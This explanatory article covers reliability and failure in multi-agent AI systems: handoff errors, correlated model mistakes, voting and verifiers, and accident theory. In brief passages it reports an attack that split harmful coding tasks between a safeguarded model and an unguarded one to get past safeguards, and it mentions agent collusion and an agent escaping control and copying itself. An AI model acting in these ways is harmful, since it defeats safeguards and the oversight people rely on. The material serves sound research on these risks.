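# Failures in multi-agent AI systems and whether ordinary engineering can manage them

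## What multi-agent AI systems are and what ordinary engineering assumes

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that divide work, pass results to one another or act in a shared environment. Developers usually build the agents on large language models, neural networks that acquire a broad range of skills by learning to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. Software around the model lets it search the web, edit files, run programs or place orders. A group of agents can fail because one of them misreads a number, or because of how the agents are connected, even when each works as intended. To manage failures in complicated machines and software, engineers write down what counts as failure, test, install backups, watch the system in use, trace causes and make repairs. Researchers disagree about how far these methods apply to groups of agents.

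### Agents, handoffs and three ways to connect them

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Gradient Institute in Australia, uses this loop to distinguish agents from fixed workflows, in which a programmer sets the order of the steps beforehand. An agent can try something else when a step fails, but this freedom also makes its behavior harder to predict.

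Two agents form a multi-agent system if one can affect what the other does or knows. It can do this through a message, a structured record or a file that both can edit. The agents can be copies of the same design, since each running copy works from its own context.

In an everyday example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks the company chatbot to book a trip to Sydney next week for a conference, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes the request to a second agent that makes bookings. This is a handoff, the point where one agent's output becomes another's input. The chatbot's message repeats the request accurately but gives no departure city. The booking agent assumes the contractor is its usual traveller, an executive from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the handoff had been a form with required fields for departure airport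 and cabin class, the booking agent could not have bought the ticket until the chatbot had asked for the missing details.

Developers could build a larger version of this travel service in three common ways. In a pipeline, one agent reads the request, the next picks flights, another finds a hotel and the last one pays. Each agent sees mainly what the previous one passed along. A second design uses an orchestrator, which is an agent or program that divides a task and combines the results. It gives flights to one worker and hotels to another, then assembles the itinerary. In the third design, the flight, hotel and budget agents work as peers with no agent in charge, exchanging proposals until they agree on a plan.

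A system's topology is the pattern of who can send work or messages to whom, and it affects how mistakes spread. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a chain can lose evidence through repeated summarising, a hub makes the coordinator a single point of failure, and densely connected peers can reinforce a false consensus. On the Sydney trip, the second summary in the pipeline might omit the departure city. If an orchestrator got the conference dates wrong, every worker would follow its instructions correctly and book for the wrong week. Among the peers, the budget agent might accept a mistaken hotel address because the flight agent had already accepted it.

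Peer agents need not share one task, either. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe networks in which the personnel, finance and IT departments of one company each run their own agent. These agents may still compete for a shared budget or work against the company's overall aim.

From interviews with Australian and other industry representatives in mid-2026, the Gradient Institute group concluded that designed coordination between agents was still rare. The main exception was programming, where coding tools start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. Customer-facing systems tend to keep only one agent active at a time and to pass on the customer's whole original request at each handoff, which makes the Sydney mistake unlikely. If today's deployed systems have a good record, that may be largely because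 their agents interact so little.

### The engineering cycle

Ordinary engineering practice starts with a definition of failure. For the travel service, a wrong booking is a failure, and so is a correct booking on a card the agent had no authority to use. The next step is to specify who may use the service, for which trips and with which tools. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only when it comes with a failure definition, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence.

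Engineers then test each part and the whole system, including with deliberate faults, such as a hotel site that stops responding. They add redundancy, perhaps a second agent that checks the itinerary against the original request. They monitor the live service for tool errors, unusual sequences of actions and bookings that people cancel. When something goes wrong, they find the root cause, fix it and add a regression test, which recreates the conditions of the old failure so that a later change can't bring it back unnoticed. Several of these steps have formal versions, such as failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail and the controls for each in a table.

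A failure definition also needs a scale of severity, because a success rate hides it. Pan and colleagues use a simple measure:

risk ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

that is, the chance of a violation times its average cost when it happens. Suppose one travel service books the wrong hotel on one trip in 50, at a cost of $200. Its risk is $4 a trip. Another fails on only one trip in 10,000, but the failure is a $100,000 payment to a stranger. Its risk is $10 a trip, although its success rate looks far better.

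The value of the cycle is easiest to see where the records are good. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 on which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. Waymo had the most events, 224, compared with 58 for Zoox, but Waymo had only 0.083 events per thousand miles and Zoox had 0.593. Cruise's rate clearly improved, falling by about 7% a month. Waymo's seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but that trend was indistinguishable from zero once the model allowed for the extra scatter in the monthly counts, so the sensible decision was to keep monitoring and not to report progress. Pan and colleagues point out that the data cover cars and not teams of agents, and they know of no comparable field record for agents. The method could be applied to agents, provided somebody logs the failures together with the hours worked or tool calls made.

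### What the cycle takes for granted

Each step in the cycle depends on an assumption that is harder to meet with agents. One is that somebody can say what counts as a failure. This is easy for a flight and for much computer code, where a program can check the output, but harder for legal work, where a qualified person has to judge the result. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure, and they consider an agent reliable when it stops and asks for help because its evidence is incomplete. Under that definition, engineers must inspect the steps of a run as well as its result.

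Debugging also assumes that engineers can reproduce a run. A language model samples its output partly at random, so an agent may act differently under identical conditions, as the Gradient Institute's 2025 study notes. Engineers can handle this by repeating a test many times and measuring how often each outcome occurs. Repetition helps less if the other agents adapt between runs, because the conditions then change.

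Root-cause analysis assumes that a failure can be traced to a particular point. Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways the search for that point can fail: the record is incomplete, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to pick out, or no decisive step exists because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. They think better record-keeping can address the first two problems. In the third case, they think only the group of participating agents can bear the responsibility, and it is then not obvious what an engineer should repair.

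Redundancy works when backups fail independently. If the agent that books the hotel and the agent that checks the booking run on the same model, they may misread the same address in the same way. Pan and colleagues therefore warn against multiplying the reliabilities of separate agents without evidence that the agents fail independently.

Finally, the cycle depends on repairs staying valid. A change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow can invalidate earlier test results for the parts it affects. In the travel service, this could happen without the company changing anything, if its supplier updated the underlying model.

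### Faults in a part and failures in the structure

A component fault is a defect that engineers can find and correct in a single agent, tool or piece of software, examined on its own. Reid and colleagues (2025) describe an example in a hypothetical factory. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K, and a purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units. The error spreads through the system, but testing the forecasting agent on similar charts could have exposed the weakness.

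A structural failure arises from how the parts are connected or respond to one another, and tests of each part alone would miss it. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a procedure that a newer one has replaced. The language model presents it as current and a technician accepts it, which leads to an incorrect action, though no single component appears to have failed. One can imagine each part passing its own test because the search returned a relevant document, the model described it faithfully, and the technician followed the company's official tool, while nobody was responsible for checking that the procedure was still in force.

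After the accident in that example, an engineer can add a requirement that the search tool return only procedures in force, and by that standard the tool was faulty. The line between a structural failure and a component fault therefore depends partly on what the specification happened to include. If only a few requirements are missing and each repair holds, a structural failure is a component fault whose requirement nobody had yet written down. But if new combinations of agents keep producing new gaps, engineers can never complete the specification.

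### The two positions

Pan and colleagues hold that established reliability principles remain a usable foundation, while new measurements and safeguards are urgent. Their approach gives several old terms a new meaning. Retraining a model or tightening its permissions counts as a repair, and misleading content can serve as a stress test in the way that heat or vibration does for a machine. They also treat interaction as something engineers can model. They cite a simulation, which Fenglian Pan and others published in 2024, of the modules that let a self-driving car perceive its surroundings. It gives each module m an error rate with two parts:

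λₘ(t) = λₘ⁰(t) + Σ λₘₙ(t), summed over every other module n

Here λₘ⁰ is the module's own rate of error and λₘₙ is the extra rate that errors in module n trigger. This model fitted the simulated data better than models that treated the modules as independent. It shows that reliability theory can cover parts whose errors trigger one another, but not that the same approach will work for agents that converse. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the agent studies they rely on use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers built in, and that the controls they recommend have no measured effect on reliability in the field.

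Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a broader case for familiar methods in *AI as Normal Technology*. They see many proven techniques between approving every action by hand and trusting the model to behave, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system past a set threshold, access limited to what a task needs, and actions that people can reverse. They expect companies to adopt these techniques because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. The essay is about AI in general, so it supports the engineering view of agent teams only by extension. Its argument also assumes that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who work with its help, which many dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they could be wrong, for example because of competitive races or an agent that escapes control and copies itself. They also observe that safety and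 commercial success went together in self-driving cars, where people could trace harm to a product, but that market pressure did much less in social media, where tracing harm is very hard. Agent teams would be more like social media in this respect if nobody could attribute their failures.

Reid and colleagues (2026) take the opposing view that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They conclude that organisations must test and govern the whole system, because some failures do not break down into failures of individual agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) apply the point to agents with different owners. They describe agents with a common goal that fail to coordinate, agents with different goals that come into conflict, and agents that collude where people want them to compete. They argue that even capable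 agents that faithfully serve their owners, and whose goals are nearly the same, can jointly produce a disaster, but this claim includes no estimate of how often that would happen.

Hammond and colleagues report one measured case, from experiments published by Jones and colleagues in 2024. An attacker split harmful tasks between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one without them. When the goal was to generate vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the combination succeeded 43% of the time. Testing each model separately would have missed most of that danger, but testing them together revealed it. A human attacker, not the models, had divided the tasks.

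The camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Engineers have always tested assembled systems as well as parts. Reid and colleagues recommend controls that Pan and colleagues would recognise, including structured handoffs, deliberately injected faults and the ability to return to an earlier state. Hammond and colleagues accept that several agents might be more robust than one. The camps still disagree about whether whole-system tests reveal the important failures before deployment, and whether anyone can then locate and repair them.

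### What would count as evidence

The case that ordinary engineering can manage these failures is stronger if people or diagnostic programs can trace most failed runs to a particular agent, tool or handoff, and if repairs there lower the whole system's failure rate and keep it low after the next update. The case is weaker if the cause remains unclear even with full records, if fixing one agent moves the failure elsewhere, or if whole systems pass realistic tests and then fail through interactions that the tests never produced.

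The most telling experiment for the structural position keeps the agents the same and changes only the connections between them. If failure rates then change substantially, testing agents one at a time cannot be enough. Failures that persist when every agent becomes more capable would also support the structural position. If stronger models or a better format for each handoff remove most of the failures, those failures came largely from weak parts and poor specifications, which engineers know how to improve.

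A dramatic incident is weaker evidence than it seems that ordinary engineering can't manage multi-agent systems. The accident may have involved many agents but been caused by one wrong setting, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without also counting the runs that went well. Repairing a fault that researchers planted is weak evidence that ordinary engineering can manage these systems, because the researchers already knew that the fault existed and where it was.

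## Reliability theory: how errors multiply and when redundancy removes them

Reliability theory is the branch of engineering that calculates how often a system fails from how often its parts fail. Applied to a team of agents, it shows that small error rates grow quickly when each step depends on the one before. Extra agents can reduce the error rate by checking the work or voting on it, provided they don't all make the same mistakes. Several research groups have measured how often language models make the same mistakes as each other.

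### Errors in a chain

Suppose a travel service books a trip in ten steps, and a wrong result at any step ruins the booking. Each step comes out right with probability p, however the earlier steps went. Two steps then both succeed with probability p × p, three with probability p × p × p, and so on:

P(all n steps right) = pⁿ

If a task takes ten steps that must all succeed, and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). More reliable steps make longer chains workable, but the success rate still falls as steps are added. At 99% a step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps almost never does.

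The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another. Without that assumption, the 60% success rate could instead be anywhere from 50% to 95%. If one trip in 20 is so confusing that every step goes wrong, and the other 19 give no trouble, each step is still right 95% of the time, and 95% of bookings succeed. If the errors never fall on the same trip, each of the ten steps spoils a different 5% of trips, and only half the bookings succeed. The formula also treats the first error as final, although an agent that sees a strange result may go back and correct it.

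A verifier is an agent that checks each step before the next one begins. If the system adds one that catches and repairs 80% of errors, the error rate at each step falls from 5% to 1%. The trip then succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

But half of the worker's errors may fall in a blind spot the verifier shares, for example if both run on the same model. If the verifier catches 80% of the other half, it catches only 40% of all errors. That leaves an error rate of 3% a step, so the chance of completing ten steps without an error is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. An engineer who had measured the 80% on planted mistakes outside the blind spot would wrongly expect 90%.

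A verifier can also introduce errors into correct work. If the verifier without a blind spot made one in every hundred correct steps wrong, the success rate would fall from 90% to about 82%.

### Voting and common causes

The other classic remedy is to give the same task to several agents and take the majority answer. Suppose three agents are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two agents err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

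3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

This treats all wrong answers as the same answer. If wrong agents give different answers, the vote is right more often because the wrong votes are split. Voting also requires each agent to be right more often than wrong. If the most common answer is wrong, adding voters makes it more likely to win.

Now suppose that in 3% of cases something makes all the agents err together. The request may be ambiguous, or they may all read the same outdated web page. To keep each agent's total error rate at 10%, its independent error rate in the remaining 97% of cases has to be about 7.2%. The majority of three is then wrong in the 3% of cases with a common cause, plus 97% of

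3 × 0.072² × 0.928 + 0.072³ ≈ 1.5%

which comes to about 4.4% in all. Adding voters reduces only the second part.

| Number of voters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, 3% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

Going from three voters to eleven cuts the error rate almost a hundredfold if errors are independent, but only by about a third if they have this common cause. With the common cause, no number of voters brings the error rate below 3%. An engineer couldn't tell which column applied by looking at each agent alone, because a single agent is wrong 10% of the time in both.

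Shared errors therefore make a chain more reliable than pⁿ suggests, because more of the errors occur in runs that would have failed anyway, but they make checking and voting less useful.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest demonstration of redundancy so far. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. In earlier experiments, leading models could solve the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

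Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent. Each agent received the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. Its answer became the next agent's input. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model.

For each move, the system collected answers until one of them had k more votes than any other. The worst case is that all wrong answers are identical. If each answer is right with probability p, the correct one then wins the vote with probability

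1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The experiment used k = 3. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, roughly what the model achieved, a wrong answer should win the vote only about once in a billion moves. Without voting, the same model would make around a thousand errors over the whole task.

The required lead grows very slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, s. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the formula shows that a lead of three votes is enough for a 95% chance of a perfect run over a million steps, and a lead of five is enough for a trillion. The total computation therefore grows in proportion to s × ln s, only a little faster than the task itself. This works only if each agent's piece of the task is small. If each agent had to produce several moves at once, the expected computation would rise exponentially with the number of moves per agent, because whole sequences would rarely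 be correct.

The system completed the puzzle without a mistake, but errors in individual votes were less independent than the formula assumes. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen positions, two separate runs never failed on the same one. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the full run. The number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues accepted long, rambling answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers removed many of these double errors. That mattered more than the small effect on the average error rate.

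One move took 18 votes to decide. The model often misread which disk was on top of the third peg and moved the wrong one. It wrote the resulting position in two ways, and the voting rule compared move and position together, so one mistake counted as two different answers. The correct answer won, perhaps helped by this split in the wrong votes. Meyerson and colleagues note that in a long task, a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make the whole process fail.

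The puzzle also suited the method unusually well. The strategy was in the prompt, so no agent had to plan. Every move had one right answer, which a simple program could compute, so the researchers could measure the error rate beforehand and choose k to match. Three short lists described the whole position, so nothing relevant could get lost in a handoff. The votes were easy to count because two answers either matched exactly or didn't.

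The travel service has few of these properties. Two good itineraries can differ in every detail, and a handoff may leave out a preference that matters later. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether agents could carry out a known plan, not whether they could find one, and that they don't know which important tasks people can break into such small pieces. In a preliminary experiment, agents also voted on how to divide a multiplication problem. They solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers, but this task also has exact answers.

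### The Six Sigma Agent

In *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Patel, Surendira and colleagues at the company Lyzr apply the same idea to office work, such as checking invoices, routing customer complaints and finding clauses in contracts. The name refers to a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Their system splits a task into small actions and has five agents perform each one, preferably on different models. Software then groups answers with similar meaning and picks the largest group. If the vote is too close, the system adds more agents, up to thirteen.

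Patel and colleagues report that a single cheap model makes 50,000 errors per million actions, five agents make 1,100, and the full system makes 3.4. These results assume that errors are independent, that each agent is right more than half the time, and that agents that err don't converge on the same wrong answer. They argue that the errors are independent because the agents use different random seeds and sampling settings. These differences vary how a model words and reasons through its answer, but they don't fill gaps in what it knows.

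The figure of 3.4 errors per million actions was also probably not measured. Patel and colleagues don't report how many tasks were completed, and they explain in an appendix that their figures follow from the voting formula with a 5% error rate. For thirteen agents, that formula gives about 1 error per million, so 3.4 appears to be the target. To support such a low rate by testing, they would need nearly 900,000 actions in a row without an error, and somebody would have to know the right answer to each.

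The paper does include an analysis of shared errors. It supposes that with probability ρ all agents share one fate, and that otherwise they err independently:

system error ≤ (1 − ρ) × independent voting error + ρ × p

where p is one agent's error rate. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.42 for repeated runs of one model, 0.18 when they vary the sampling, and about 0.08 across model families. Putting in ρ = 0.08 and p = 5% gives 0.4%, or about 4,000 errors per million. This is over a thousand times the headline figure.

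They nevertheless conclude that eleven agents could tolerate a correlation of 0.99 and still meet the standard. This can't be right, since by their own calculation even fully independent agents need a team of thirteen. By the inequality above, thirteen agents could tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005. The real error rate could be lower or higher than 4,000 per million, because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often seven of thirteen agents fail together, but the published numbers don't support the claim of 3.4 per million.

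Adding agents only after a close vote is a sensible way to save money, and it helps with errors that differ from agent to agent. It does nothing when all five agents give the same wrong answer, because a unanimous vote doesn't trigger the extra agents. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't correct errors that all the agents share.

Uneven difficulty also makes voting less reliable, even if agents err independently on each action. In one of the paper's examples, four of thirteen agents misjudged an exception in a software contract. Suppose one action in a hundred were this hard, so that each agent had a 30% chance of error. By the voting formula, a majority of thirteen would get about 6% of those actions wrong. Those errors alone would come to about 600 per million actions, however easy the other actions were.

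### Evidence on shared errors

In the 1970s and 1980s, some software engineers proposed having separate teams write several versions of a critical program and letting the versions vote. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification, without working together. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million test inputs.

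The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were very reliable, and six of them never failed. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and as many as eight did on a few. This was far more than would be expected if the programs failed independently, and Knight and Leveson rejected that assumption at the 99% confidence level. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately make mistakes on the same ones. Using several versions can still help, because most failures of one program can be outvoted, but engineers can't calculate the benefit by multiplying failure rates.

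Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture tended to share more errors, and so did larger and more accurate models, even when their providers differed.

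Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is needed because two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree often even if their errors are unrelated. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, a direct problem for verifiers. If the trend continues, better models will make fewer errors, but a second model will miss a larger share of them. Both studies cover models from early 2025 and before, so they can't show whether the trend has continued.

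Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested agents on teamwork rather than exam questions, using pairs in which one agent handed work to the other. They registered their main hypotheses in advance, ran 18,000 missions, and scored the results with a fixed program to avoid the shared errors an AI judge could introduce. When both agents ran on the same model, Mistral Small, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did.

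Suppose, for illustration, that each of two agents fails on 10% of missions. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of missions. With the measured overlap, both would fail on about 9.5%, so the second agent would add almost no protection.

The raw 90% is hard to interpret by itself because some missions may have been difficult for any model and, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out, this kind of measure also depends on how often each agent fails. Comparing pairs is more informative. When the researchers replaced the second agent's model with a different one, the association between failures fell significantly, as it did in two other team structures. Using a model from another vendor did not measurably reduce it further. As a control, they kept one same-model pair unchanged in every condition, and its result did not shift in any of fifteen comparisons.

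These studies support using different models for worker and verifier, but not treating the two as independent. Even quite different methods can share errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a study by McDonnell and others in which three conventional machine-learning programs, each using a different algorithm, sorted security alerts and hospital cases. The programs erred together 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

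Engineers can measure how often parts fail together. Without information about dependence, the guaranteed reliability of a system is often too low to be useful. If four parts must all work and each works 75% of the time, their failures might never overlap, so that one part is always failing and the system never works. Bhardwaj and colleagues record how often combinations of agents succeed together, then calculate the lowest system reliability consistent with those records. On data from a four-stage pipeline, using fourteen of these measurements instead of ten raised the guaranteed reliability from about 25% to 41%.

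This guarantee is still low, but it is not overstated. Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that fitting a standard model of dependence can be worse than using none. If the model is wrong, more data makes the estimate look more precise, but it stays centred on the wrong value. Pan and colleagues recommend measuring joint runs in this way, although it takes more testing.

### Limits on what a team can know

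Voting and checking can correct mistakes in the use of information, but they can't supply information that nobody has. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, state this as a theorem. They picture a team as a network through which messages flow in one direction, without loops. E is everything that enters from outside, such as the request, retrieved documents and the results of tools. Y is the correct answer and A is the team's final action. Then

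average loss from A ≥ V(E)

where V(E) is the lowest average loss that any decision rule could achieve with the information E.

This holds because each message depends only on outside information, earlier messages and chance. A single ideal decision-maker who held E could therefore imitate the entire team and do at least as well. Planners, critics and reviewers who all read the same documents can't beat this decision-maker.

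Handoffs can make the team do worse than the ideal. Under a common way of scoring probability forecasts, the loss along a chain is the sum of the information about the right answer lost at each handoff. Later agents cannot recover that information without going back to the source. In the Sydney booking, once a message omits the departure city, somebody has to ask the traveller again to recover it.

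Under the theorem, a verifier can raise the ceiling only by bringing in new information, for example by running the code, querying the airline's database or asking the customer. Developers often group this with having a critic re-read the team's notes, which adds no new information and so can't raise the ceiling.

Ao and colleagues tested relays of AI agents on 200 multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-4.1 mini alone answered 90.7% correctly. When two agents relayed the problem in free text, accuracy fell to 41.2%, and with five agents it was 22.5%, slightly worse than guessing among four options. A relay of three agents scored 43.5% with ordinary messages and 75.2% when the agents passed on probabilities for the answers.

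These drops are much larger than the theorem requires. The theorem allows a relay that loses nothing, such as one that forwards the original question with every message. The experiment mainly shows how much damage a bad handoff can do.

The effect of new information was just as large. On 200 questions about invented facts, which no model could have seen in training, accuracy rose from 24.3% to 82.7% when the model could look the facts up. Access to Wikipedia didn't help on the exam questions, where the model already knew most of the answers.

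This theorem compares a team with an ideal reasoner, and real models fall short of that ideal, so it is easy to read too much into the result. In the Hanoi experiment, the voting agents received no new information. An ideal reasoner would have solved the puzzle alone, since the rules determine every move. The actual model could not solve it alone but did with voting. More computation on the same evidence can thus improve a real system a great deal, and Ao and colleagues themselves note that models do better when they reason for longer.

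Dividing the work can help for the same reason. A model may lose track in a very long document but handle each chapter well. A second model trained on different data may have information that the first lacks, which counts as new information under the theorem. The theorem also does not account for speed, cost, or the added safety when no single agent has both the company's card and access to the open web. It does show that a team's structure cannot make up for evidence the team never received.

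By the same reasoning, Ao and colleagues show that the system should hand a case to a person when the expected loss from acting on the information it has exceeds the expected loss from human review, including the review's cost and delay. Disagreement between agents is not enough to decide this. For example, no human is needed when agents split over two equally good hotels, but one may be needed when five copies of one model agree and a mistake would cause a large loss.

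Ao and colleagues also argue that a fair comparison between a team and a single agent gives both the same outside information and the same capacity to pass it on to the final decision. Otherwise, a team with an extra search tool or a larger shared workspace may do better because it has more information, not because of how it is organised.

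## Accident theory and system-level analysis: failures without a faulty part

Reliability theory starts from the errors of individual parts, but some accidents happen even though every part works. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 as such an accident. The landing legs produced a burst of spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal for those legs. The software interpreted the signals as touchdown, as it was required to, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs, software and engines all met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how the legs and the engine software would interact.

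Researchers disagree about whether such accidents are inevitable in some systems, but engineers have developed methods for finding dangerous interactions in advance. Both the theory and the methods came from work on power stations, aircraft and spacecraft, and researchers have only recently applied them to AI agents.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the best-known theory of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He called accidents "normal" when a system's design makes them inevitable, even if they are rare.

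*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines the two conditions in Perrow's normal accident theory. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one quickly affects many others. Complexity allows small faults to combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling spreads the effects before anyone understands what is happening. A loosely coupled system can absorb the same faults because there is time and slack to correct them.

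People usually respond to an accident by adding a safeguard, but Perrow argued that safeguards make a system more complex and can cause accidents themselves. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Backups can also encourage people to take risks. Leveson and colleagues point out that NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather partly because managers trusted a second rubber seal to hold if the first one failed. When the first seal failed, it caused the second to fail too.

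Perrow concluded that some technologies should not exist. After the 2011 nuclear disaster in Japan, he repeated in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow, 2011) that some complex systems with catastrophic potential cannot be made safe by any human effort.

His point about safeguards also applies, on a smaller scale, to agents. A reviewing agent adds another handoff and more text for the others to interpret. People may also check the results less carefully because they know a reviewer exists.

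### High-reliability organisations and Leveson's criticism

The optimistic reply came from research on high-reliability organisations, which do hazardous work with very few accidents. Karlene Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began this research at Berkeley in the mid-1980s, and that Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams.

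They attributed the good safety records to how people worked. Staff paid attention to small failures, distrusted simple explanations, and let the person with the most expertise decide in a crisis. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. These organisations also used redundancy, such as having at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft.

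Leveson and colleagues criticise both sides for vague definitions. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners rarely crash. He rated manufacturing as much safer, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' coupling partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

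The high-reliability researchers had studied systems that were not tightly coupled. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. The designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited and controlled the handoff of aircraft between sectors, and kept aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. A sailor's power to abort a landing on an aircraft carrier works because the airspace around the ship is usually almost empty. At busy airports, pilots who aborted a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off on another runway.

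Leveson and colleagues also distinguish reliability, the probability that a part meets its specification, from safety, which is freedom from unacceptable losses. The spacecraft was unsafe even though the lander's parts were reliable. Voting and checking can make each agent more reliable at its assigned job, but they don't help if the jobs conflict when every agent does them correctly.

This criticism weakens Perrow's pessimism more than it weakens his two conditions. Interactive complexity and tight coupling make accidents harder to prevent, but engineers can often choose a simpler or more loosely coupled design. Leveson and colleagues consider redundancy one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, separate the parts, or add an interlock that blocks a dangerous action.

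### Which conditions do groups of agents meet?

Groups of agents easily become interactively complex. Reid and colleagues (2026) list free-text handoffs as a risk factor, along with the gap between what a person means by an instruction and how an agent interprets it. Designers can reduce this complexity with fixed forms and fewer connections, but some remains because agents choose many of their actions as they run.

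Designers have more choice about tight coupling. Agents act so quickly that a failure can spread before a person has time to intervene, as it did among automated traders in the 2010 Flash Crash. But even fast agents can be loosely coupled. If the travel service holds each reservation for a day before it pays, somebody has time to notice the wrong departure city. Spending limits, reversible actions and separate workspaces also loosen the coupling.

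Making an agent wait for approval slows it down, and restricting it tightly makes it less flexible. These measures also require control over the connection, and a company usually can't slow down agents that belong to a supplier or competitor.

### Two sellers and a book about flies

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. The biologist Michael Eisen followed the prices and worked out the cause, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

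Both rules made commercial sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and was relying on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. If somebody ordered the book, bordeebook would have to buy a copy elsewhere, so it needed a price well above profnath's.

Suppose that bordeebook's price is B at the start of a day. Profnath changes its price to 0.9983 × B, and bordeebook then changes its own to

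1.270589 × 0.9983 × B ≈ 1.2684 × B

After n days, the price is

B × 1.2684ⁿ

It therefore rises by about 27% a day and doubles roughly every three days.

The prices Eisen published confirm the two multipliers. When he first looked, profnath was asking $1,730,045.91, which puts bordeebook's price at about $2.2 million. Two more rounds of repricing should have brought bordeebook's price to $3,536,674, and Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57. Another eight rounds should have brought it to about $23,698,700, and it peaked on April 18 at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, apparently because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

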